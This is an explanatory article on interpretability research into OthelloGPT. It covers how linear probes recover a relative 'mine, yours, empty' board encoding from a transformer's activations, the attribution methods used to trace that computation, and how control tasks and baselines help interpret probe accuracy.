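# Tracing how sequence models compute through linear representations of a world state

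## The game, the model and the idea of tracing a computation

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a musical note or a move in a game, from the items before it. What can come next often depends on something the sequence does not show. For example, a list of chess moves does not show where the pieces stand, but their positions determine which moves are legal. Researchers ask whether a network given only the list learns to encode the positions, and whether it uses that encoding to make its predictions. An internal encoding that meets both conditions is a world model in the narrow sense of the term, which also has many looser uses.

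The interest began with language models. Some critics argued that a network trained to predict the next word can learn only surface correlations, with no model of the process behind the text. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph. In a board game, however, a short program can compute the true position after any list of moves. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models trained on chess moves predict legal moves with high accuracy and appear to track the board, but they did not examine how the models might encode it internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined this encoding in *Emergent World Representations*, using the simpler game of Othello. Much later work uses either their trained network, OthelloGPT, or a close copy of it.

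### Othello and its hidden state

In Othello, two players, Black and White, play on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one face and white on the other. Black moves first. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line, in any of the eight directions, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. Every outflanked disc flips to the mover's colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and a player who has no legal move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

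Li and colleagues use the letter for the row, counted from the top, and the number for the column. Tournament players use letters for columns, so the same label can name different squares in the two notations. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black's four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4.

Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 is directly below it, and the black disc on E5 is below that. The white disc now lies between two black ones, so it flips to black. White can then legally play C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, the black disc on D5 lies diagonally between the white discs on C6 and E4, so it flips back to white.

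| Square | Start | After Black plays C5 | After White replies C6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black | black |
| C6 | empty | empty | white |
| D4 | black | black | black |
| D5 | white | black | white |
| E4 | white | white | white |
| E5 | black | black | black |

The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but the move list contains only C5 and C6. No list contains D5, because the four central squares are full from the start. Had White played C4 instead, D4 would have flipped and D5 would have stayed black. The rules are therefore needed to work out the board state from the moves, meaning which squares are empty and what colour each disc is. Li and colleagues point out that a weighted sum over the moves is enough to tell whether a square is occupied, but the colour of its disc is generally not a linear function of the moves. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current board and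 whose turn it is, so a network that had the board would have nearly everything it needs to identify legal moves.

### OthelloGPT and its training

Li and colleagues gave the network as little information about the game as they could. Each of the 60 playable squares has one token, an arbitrary index number, and a game is a sequence of these tokens. The input doesn't indicate that C4 lies below B4, or even that there is a board. The network has 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and internal vectors of width 512. Its weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to raise the probability the network assigns to the actual next move.

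The main training set holds 20 million games of random legal moves, and the validation set holds another 3,796,010. Because the moves are random, there is no strategy to learn. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes each move as chosen uniformly from the legal ones. If so, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

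Li and colleagues measured accuracy by checking, at each step of the validation games, whether the network's top-ranked next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network of the same design and 5.17% for a separate network trained on championship games between human experts. The championship network had only about 112,000 training games, and the players in them were trying to win, so its higher error rate than the random-game network's could come from less data, strategic play or both. The name OthelloGPT on its own refers to the network trained on random games.

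Checking only whether the network's top-ranked move is legal is a lenient test, because in a position with ten legal moves the network can pass by ranking any of them first. Li and colleagues switched to a stricter score for their later experiments, partly because results on this test were already near the maximum. The new score compares the network's N highest-ranked moves with the position's N legal moves.

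Memorization of the training games is unlikely to explain the network's legal moves. Common estimates put the size of Othello's game tree near 10^58, so a random game soon departs from every game in the training set. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the tree. On sequences absent from its training, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

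This rules out a lookup table of move sequences, but little else. Different move orders can lead to the same position, as Li and colleagues note, so some boards in the test games may also have occurred in training, although the network never receives a board as input. C5 also still appears in the training games as a later move. And the network might handle new sequences without encoding a board, by using many local rules of thumb about which moves tend to become legal after which others. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network holds at each layer and each position in the sequence.

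### How a transformer adds up its parts

OthelloGPT is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each move in the list, it keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, which starts as a learned embedding of that move's token. Each layer adds to the vector twice, first through its attention heads and then through its multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer (layer 7, counting from 0), a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

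Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks this operation into three steps. The head first multiplies the vector at each position up to the current one by a matrix to get a value vector. It then averages these value vectors, using weights that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the running vector at the current position. The head computes the weights, called the attention pattern, separately by comparing the current position's vector with the others, so where it reads from is independent of what it copies.

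An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The nonlinear function allows combinations that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a value that is high only when one square is black and its neighbour is white.

Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the running vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. At the end of OthelloGPT, the stream at each position is the sum of 73 vectors, leaving constant terms aside: one embedding, 64 head outputs and 8 MLP outputs. Each component's output stays in the stream, where later layers can use it, unless a later component cancels it.

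The transformer's design also prevents OthelloGPT from tracking the board as a person would, by updating the position after each move, up to 60 times in a row. Nanda and colleagues observe that applying updates recursively like this would take as many layers as the game has moves. OthelloGPT has 8 layers, so it would have to work out the board some other way.

### Features as directions

Searching for an encoded board requires a guess about how the network encodes it. The usual guess is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features (properties of their input) as directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed vector w with as many entries as the activation x, and the dot product w·x, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, gives the feature's value. The architecture gives some reason to expect this, because every component reads the residual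 stream through a matrix, which computes weighted sums. All later components can therefore read, in a single step, a feature stored along a direction.

Nanda and colleagues credit the idea to Tomas Mikolov and co-workers, who found in 2013 that the vectors a language model learns for words roughly obey arithmetic, so that king minus queen is close to man minus woman. Adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male noun therefore gives a result close to the vector for its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of the present wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others on toy models, and counts 2 new papers using the phrase in that year and 447 in 2025.

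The well-known early evidence was mixed. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows any particular feature to be an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. For OthelloGPT, such a claim might be that after layer 5, over random games, a fixed set of directions gives the state of each square. Nanda and colleagues found directions of this kind after changing how they labelled the discs.

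### Splitting a value into its sources

Linearity matters for more than convenience, because the residual stream is itself a sum. Let x = o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ, where each oᵢ is the output of one component. For any direction w,

w·x = w·o₁ + w·o₂ + … + w·oₙ.

Each term on the right is the amount that one component wrote along w, and splitting a feature into these terms is called direct attribution. A feature that only a nonlinear function can read cannot, in general, be split this way, because the effect of each component depends on what all the others wrote.

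In an invented example, a stream of width 4 has four components, and the direction for "C5 is occupied" is w = (1, 1, 0, −1).

| Component | Output oᵢ | w·oᵢ | w·oᵢ divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (2, 1, −1, −2) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum x | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 6 | 3 |

Head A wrote most of the value, and head B wrote in the opposite direction. The next step is to use head A's attention pattern to see which earlier moves it read from.

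The last column covers a complication, layer normalisation. Before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the final logits, the transformer rescales its vector by subtracting the mean of the vector's numbers, dividing by their standard deviation and applying fixed learned weights. The subtraction can be split over components, but the divisor can't, because it depends on the whole sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) gives the exact form, in which each component's output, minus its own mean, is divided by the standard deviation of the total. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly writes the difference between two logits as a sum of component terms over one shared divisor.

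In the example, x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so every amount halves and the ranking stays the same. Comparisons across positions are less reliable. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that the divisor is roughly the same for all heads at one step of a sequence but varies from step to step.

Because the components share a divisor, the amounts also don't reliably predict the effect of removing a component. Removing head A lowers the normalised value from 3 to 1.41, rather than to the 0.5 the table implies, because the remaining vector, (0, 1, −1, 0), has a standard deviation of only about 0.71. Trained networks add a second discrepancy, because later components receive a changed input and may compensate for part of what was removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) therefore treats direct attribution as likely to overstate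 the effect of a removal and pairs it with activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from a different run and observe the output.

The split is exact for a direction fitted to the raw residual stream, as Nanda and colleagues fitted theirs, because no normalisation intervenes. The normalisation's divisor matters again when one asks how the next layer reads the board. Elhage and colleagues set it aside as a variable scaling. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces circuits in a smaller 6-layer Othello transformer and approximates the whole operation as linear.

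Direct attribution also credits the last component to write, even if that component only transformed what earlier components supplied, and no correction to the divisor fixes this. Finding the source requires tracing the computation backwards through the earlier components. This is fairly easy for an attention head, whose output is linear in its input when the attention pattern is held fixed, but much harder for an MLP layer, which is nonlinear.

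### What there is to establish

If OthelloGPT encodes the board, researchers could study its computation in two stages, asking which components turn the moves into a board and which turn the board into a set of legal moves. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A representation has formed when a linear function recovers the feature from the activations, and the network uses it when changing the representation changes the output to match. A network could form a readable board as a by-product and make its predictions another way. Even if it does use the board, it might compute it through a tangle of special cases that nobody can describe. Researchers therefore have to ask whether OthelloGPT encodes the state of the game, whether its predictions depend on that encoding, and whether anyone can follow, component by component, how the network computes the board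 and uses it.

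## Probing: reading the board from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation from a trained network and predicts a property of the input, such as the state of one square of the board. Researchers train the probe on pairs of activations and correct answers, and leave the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new pairs, the activations carry information about the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract. But a powerful probe may extract information that the network's later layers could not easily use.

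The simplest probe for a square is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation, a vector of 512 numbers in OthelloGPT, and W is a learned matrix with one row for each of the square's three possible states. Each row is a direction whose dot product with x is the score for that state, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. All 64 squares together need 192 rows. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two directions per square are enough, one separating the two players' discs and one separating empty squares from occupied ones.

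A two-layer probe adds a nonlinear step:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The matrix W₂ turns the activation into a chosen number of hidden values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. This probe is a small neural network, so it can compute a feature that can't be read from any single direction in x, such as whether exactly one of two other features is present.

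### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on OthelloGPT to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe misclassified on validation data.

| Activation after layer | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
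| 6 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did only a little better on this network than on an untrained one, where their lowest error was 26.7%. The two-layer probes improved steadily up to layer 6. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The board was harder to read from the network trained on championship games, where the lowest errors were 23.6% for the linear probes and 9.4% for the two-layer ones.

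Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long each had been in its current state. Two-layer probes with a moderate number of hidden values were most accurate on squares that had kept their state for some moves but not very many. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network registers a change with some delay and later starts to lose that information.

They concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". If so, direct attribution would not work on the board.

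### Mine, yours and empty

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered two explanations for these results. The network might use a nonlinear code, or it might store simpler features as directions, from which the two-layer probe computed the colours. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a nonlinear one.

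The clue came from individual neurons in the MLP layers. Some were active on the odd moves in one game and the even moves in another. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the same pair with the colours swapped when White was to move. In both cases, the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 belongs to the player to move.

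Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each probe was close to perfect on its own positions. For each square, the direction separating black from white in one probe was nearly the negative of the corresponding direction in the other. The test was a little easier than Li's because Nanda left out the first and last few moves of each game.

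Nanda and colleagues followed this with a systematic comparison. They labelled each square as mine, yours or empty from the view of the player to move (relative encoding), and trained a single linear probe per layer on all positions. The probes converged within about 100,000 training samples. The best accuracies across layers on 1,000 held-out games were as follows.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
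|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe trained on relative labels slightly outperforms a two-layer probe trained on absolute colours. Accuracy falls towards the end of the game, and Nanda and colleagues do not establish why.

Their layer-by-layer figures for the relative probe probably start one layer later than those for the absolute-colour probes. They give the relative probe 90.9% at the very start of the residual stream, where the absolute-colour probes get about 62%. The stream at that point contains little more than an embedding of the latest move, which is not enough to determine nine tenths of the board. A one-layer shift would not change the best scores.

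Nanda and colleagues also found directions that represent whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting no flip. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe detects most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. The F1 score peaked at 97.1 out of 100.

### Why the labels make the difference

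A short calculation explains the failure with black and white. For an occupied square, let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = tm.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | c = t × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
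| Black | opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

The disc is black when t and m agree and white when they differ. This is the exclusive-or pattern, the standard example of a function that a weighted sum cannot compute.

Suppose the activation holds t and m as directions, and a linear probe for black scores each disc as at + bm + k. The score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding them gives k > 0. The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, and adding those gives k < 0, so no choice of a, b and k satisfies all four inequalities.

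Nanda's pair of probes shows the same thing geometrically. The direction for "mine" is the direction for black when Black is to move and the direction for white when White is to move. Training a single probe for black on both kinds of position therefore produces opposite corrections that largely cancel.

The size of the failure also fits this account. After n moves the board holds n + 4 discs, so about 53% of the squares are occupied on average over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be right about 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0%, and Li and colleagues' lowest error corresponds to an accuracy of 79.6%. Some of the accuracy above 73% could come from t alone, because each move adds at least two discs to the mover's side. The player who has just moved therefore tends to have more discs, and guessing that player's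 colour beats chance.

A two-layer probe can compute the product with two hidden values per square, because ReLU(t + m) + ReLU(−t − m) − 1 equals +1 in both black cases and −1 in both white ones. Nanda suspects that Li's probes learned something like this, though he did not check their weights. Even without that check, the calculation shows that the probes' success is compatible with a linear code for ownership.

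Relative labels change in an unfamiliar way during a game. The table uses the short opening from the description of the rules, in which Black plays C5 and White replies with C6.

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | yours | mine |
| C6 | empty | empty | yours |
| D4 | mine | yours | mine |
| D5 | yours | yours | yours |
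| E4 | yours | mine | yours |
| E5 | mine | yours | mine |

Whenever the turn passes, every disc that did not flip swaps its label. A disc that did flip keeps the label "yours", because its owner and the point of view change at the same time. D5 flips twice here, and its label stays the same throughout.

OthelloGPT does not update a stored board from move to move, which would be awkward with relative labels because nearly every entry would change on every move. Relative labels make it simpler to get from the board to the legal moves. If every disc changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's, so with relative labels the same legality rule works for both players.

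### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Li's games. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Models with different architectures can therefore learn to predict legal moves.

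Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other instead of training probes for the board. They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the whole representation. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's on the same games, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the real ones. They fitted some maps on matched positions and others without matching, using a technique from research on translating words between languages. The similarities ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%.

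Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave, but two models can have similar activations because both encode the latest move, the number of moves so far or the legal replies, which would not show that either encodes the board. The choice of the final layer adds to the problem, since activations there feed directly into the predicted move and should be similar in any two models that make similar predictions. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their top-ranked moves in random games were still illegal. The abstract's figure of 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" does not match any of the alignment scores listed in the paper. The experiments extend the result on legal moves to more architectures, but not the finding that models represent the board linearly.

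### Shared structure in the probe directions

A linear probe treats its 192 directions as unrelated, even though many of the facts they represent are related. For example, "C5 is mine" involves the same square as "C5 is empty" and the same owner as "C6 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether the directions for related facts also share components.

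They used the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to store symbolic structures in vectors. Each square s has a vector r_s, and each state c has a vector f_c. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg call the states colours, although they are mine, yours and empty. To record that a square has a certain state, one multiplies every entry of the square's vector by every entry of the state's vector, which gives a matrix. The whole board is the sum of 64 such matrices, called the binding matrix:

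B = Σₛ rₛ f_c(s)ᵀ

where c(s) is the state of square s. The score for any pairing of a square with a state is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

If the square vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying by rₛ removes every other square's contribution. The score is then the dot product of f_c with the vector of the square's true state. If there are fewer dimensions than squares, the square vectors can't all be at right angles, so the other squares affect the score a little.

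The probe learns the square vectors, the state vectors and a linear map M that turns an activation x into a binding matrix. It scores each pair of square and state as rₛᵀ M(x) f_c, which is still a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The factorised probe is therefore a linear probe whose 192 directions must be built from 64 square vectors, three state vectors and one shared map.

The factorised probe, with 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for states, reached 99% accuracy, the same as an ordinary linear probe. It has 56,582 parameters, about 58% of the linear probe's 98,304. The real reduction is smaller, because one of the linear probe's three directions for each square is redundant. Without the redundant directions, the linear probe needs 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the factorised probe has about 86% as many.

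Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether this saving reflects only generic redundancy among the 192 directions. They compressed the linear probe with a truncated singular value decomposition, which gives the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank. With as many parameters as the factorised probe, the compressed probe's accuracy fell to 85%, and it needed about 50% more parameters to get back to 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the factorised probe, which was trained for accuracy within its constraint, whereas the truncation only approximates the weights of an unconstrained probe. The gap of 14 percentage points still suggests that the division into squares and states captures more than generic redundancy.

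The factorised probe also gives a direction for each square and state, computed by passing rₛ and f_c back through M. With 64 dimensions for squares, these directions matched those of separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. This match is almost guaranteed, because 64 dimensions are enough to give every square its own independent vector, which makes the factorised probe equivalent to the linear one. A probe with 56 dimensions is a more informative test because it can't give every square an independent vector, and its directions were still very similar to the linear ones.

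Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg then used the factorised probe to edit the board during a run. To change a square's state, they replaced that square's term in the binding matrix, translated the difference back into activation space and added it to the residual stream at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves of the altered board with almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once. Simply adding the linear probe's directions worked as well, so we can't tell from these edits which probe better describes how the network works. The researchers tried a range of edit strengths on each test position for both methods, which makes low error counts easier to reach.

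### The shape of the board in the probes

The probes' weights show traces of the board's layout, although OthelloGPT could only have inferred from the games which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues projected each probe's weight vectors into three dimensions and connected neighbouring squares, which produced a shape resembling a grid. Probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the grid, so some of this pattern comes from the move sequences.

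Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg measured the effect with their square vectors. For each square, they took the vectors closest to its own, as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. They also found that the number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors.

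They compared this with two control probes. The first was trained on boards with every square's state chosen at random, and only 3% of the variation depended on distance. The second was trained on realistic boards but with artificial activations, in which each pairing of square and state had its own random vector, and 24% of the variation depended on distance. Neighbouring squares often hold related discs, which alone produces some board-like geometry, but OthelloGPT's activations contain more of it than the statistics of the boards explain.

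The state vectors are simpler, and the probe needs at least two dimensions for them. The main axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the two players' discs. A linear probe needs these same two contrasts for each square.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that OthelloGPT's linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation. They do not claim that the network computes tensor products or stores squares and owners separately, and they did not study how this structure relates to the network's mechanisms.

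### Why a network might encode features as directions

Nanda and colleagues suggest informally that representing features as directions suits a network that computes weighted sums, because each neuron can detect its own combination of features, such as "D1 is yours and E2 is mine". They leave a full explanation to later work.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves a more formal result in a simplified model of text. Each context and each next word has an underlying set of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal and whether the person is female. A word determines the values of all the concepts, while a context determines only some. The model gives every context d a vector f(d) and every word y a vector g(y), and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(f(d)·g(y)), as in the last step of a transformer.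 A concept is linear if changing it moves g(y) in the same direction, whatever the values of the other concepts.

The words "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. In a context d, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)), where f(d) is the context's vector and g gives each word's vector. Suppose the model has learned the correct odds, and the odds of male against female are the same for royals as for everyone else. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with the vector of every context that leaves gender open. Any difference between these two vectors is therefore orthogonal to all of those context vectors.

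Equal odds in every context is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't need it. When the context settles the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have zero probability, and training keeps adjusting the difference vector to bring that probability down. For each pair of words, this amounts to a classification problem in which the difference vector has to separate the contexts that settle on one gender from those that settle on the other. Earlier work shows that gradient descent on such a problem turns the vector towards the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every pair of words that differs only in gender, so all of their difference vectors end up pointing the same way. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss. Jiang and colleagues report that simulations and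 tests on the language model LLaMA-2 agree with their predictions.

This theory does not transfer directly to OthelloGPT's board. It assumes that the next word reveals every concept's value, whereas a single Othello move reveals very little of the position. Lee and colleagues also point out, in their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, that the theory applies only to the activation just before the output, and the board is readable well before that point. The informal argument about neurons and weighted sums is more relevant to intermediate layers, though nobody has used it to prove that training must produce such a code.

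### Exceptions, and the choice of variables

Some features need more than one direction. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, Joshua Engels and co-workers found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and the months of the year as a similar one. A circle needs two coordinates per point, but it can space the seven days evenly and keep each day next to the ones before and after it, which a single direction can't do. The survey also lists a spiral code for numbers in models that add two-digit numbers, and a recurrent network's code for position, in which different values lie on concentric shells.

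A linear probe can decode a feature perfectly and still miss its geometry. If a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear classifiers would identify every day correctly without revealing the circle. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a similar case in a small transformer trained to multiply. Its representations of digits form separate clusters, and a direction towards each cluster is enough to decode the digit. Together, the clusters form a pentagonal prism whose layout reflects whether a digit is odd or even and its remainder after division by five.

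How often two words occur together in the training data may also affect whether a model encodes their relation linearly. In two language models covered by the survey, researchers found linear codes for the relations in common pairings, such as a country and its capital, but not in rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which variable the researcher probes for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

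One could raise the same objection to the Othello result, since a researcher who is free to invent variables can make almost any code linear. But relative labels leave little room for this, because they add only one fact to the colours, whose turn it is, and apply it the same way to all 64 squares. They also match the rules of the game, where whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's.

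The four-case argument also works in reverse, because ownership is the product of colour and turn. If a network stored black and white as directions, a linear probe for mine and yours would fail for the same reason that Li's linear probes failed on OthelloGPT. A low linear probe score is therefore evidence against a linear code only for the labels that the researcher tried.

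## What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A linear probe trained on relative labels reads 99.6% of squares correctly from OthelloGPT's activations. That score leaves four things open. Most squares might be easy to guess from the moves without working out any flips. The probe might do part of the computation itself. The network might not use the information that the probe finds. And the score doesn't show how the network computes the board from the moves.

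### What the probe can compute by itself

The move list determines the board, so some function could compute the board from any activation that preserves the whole list. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input.

A common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did. Hewitt and Liang added a second check, the control task. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence it appears in. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels,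 so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden values | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden values | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

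The large two-layer probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real labels, but it memorises far more.

Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from a random-network baseline. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network given the same word vectors. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe could identify individual words more easily in the untrained network, and that on the second layer it had to rely on something ELMo had learned.

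Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper gave evidence against this.

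The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could score well from position alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a hidden state, as OthelloGPT does, and shuffles whole label histories between sequences. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes stayed at the 24% accuracy that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

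For OthelloGPT, black and white labels provide a rough control. A linear probe for black, white and empty has the same inputs and number of weights as one for the relative labels mine, yours and empty, yet it scores only 75.0%. A probe that cannot combine a disc's relative label with whose turn it is could hardly work out a game's flips. The network must therefore have worked out most of the flips, unless the relative labels are easy to guess from the moves.

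### What the input already gives away

Some properties are easy to predict from the input. The word alone settles most parts of speech, for example. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the score of a probe on some baseline B, such as word vectors that ignore context, from the score on the activation x:

Perf(x) − Perf(B)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's is misleading. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words that can have more than one. Such words are rare, so the layer's probe would score below the baseline, and the difference would suggest that the layer encodes nothing of interest.

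Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline joined to the activation and another on the baseline joined to zeros:

Perf([B; x]) − Perf([B; 0])

The score now counts whatever information the activation adds, with no penalty for what it lacks. In RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers after its word vectors, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades.

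If the score is the negative log-loss, this difference estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, x)

Here Y is the property, V is the chosen family of probes, and H_V is the lowest average log-loss any probe in the family can reach. Restricting the family matters because computation cannot add information in the ordinary sense. As Hewitt and colleagues note, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text, but the plain text is far easier to use. Similarly, OthelloGPT cannot add information about the board to the move list, but it can put that information in a form from which a weighted sum can recover it.

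### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A preprint of October 2026 adds an upper reference point. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between a floor, which is the best prediction from a declared set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

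A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means that it extracts everything the input allows. For a numerical target T, the score is R², the share of variance explained. With simple inputs O and full input I, the two reference points are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

For categories such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead.

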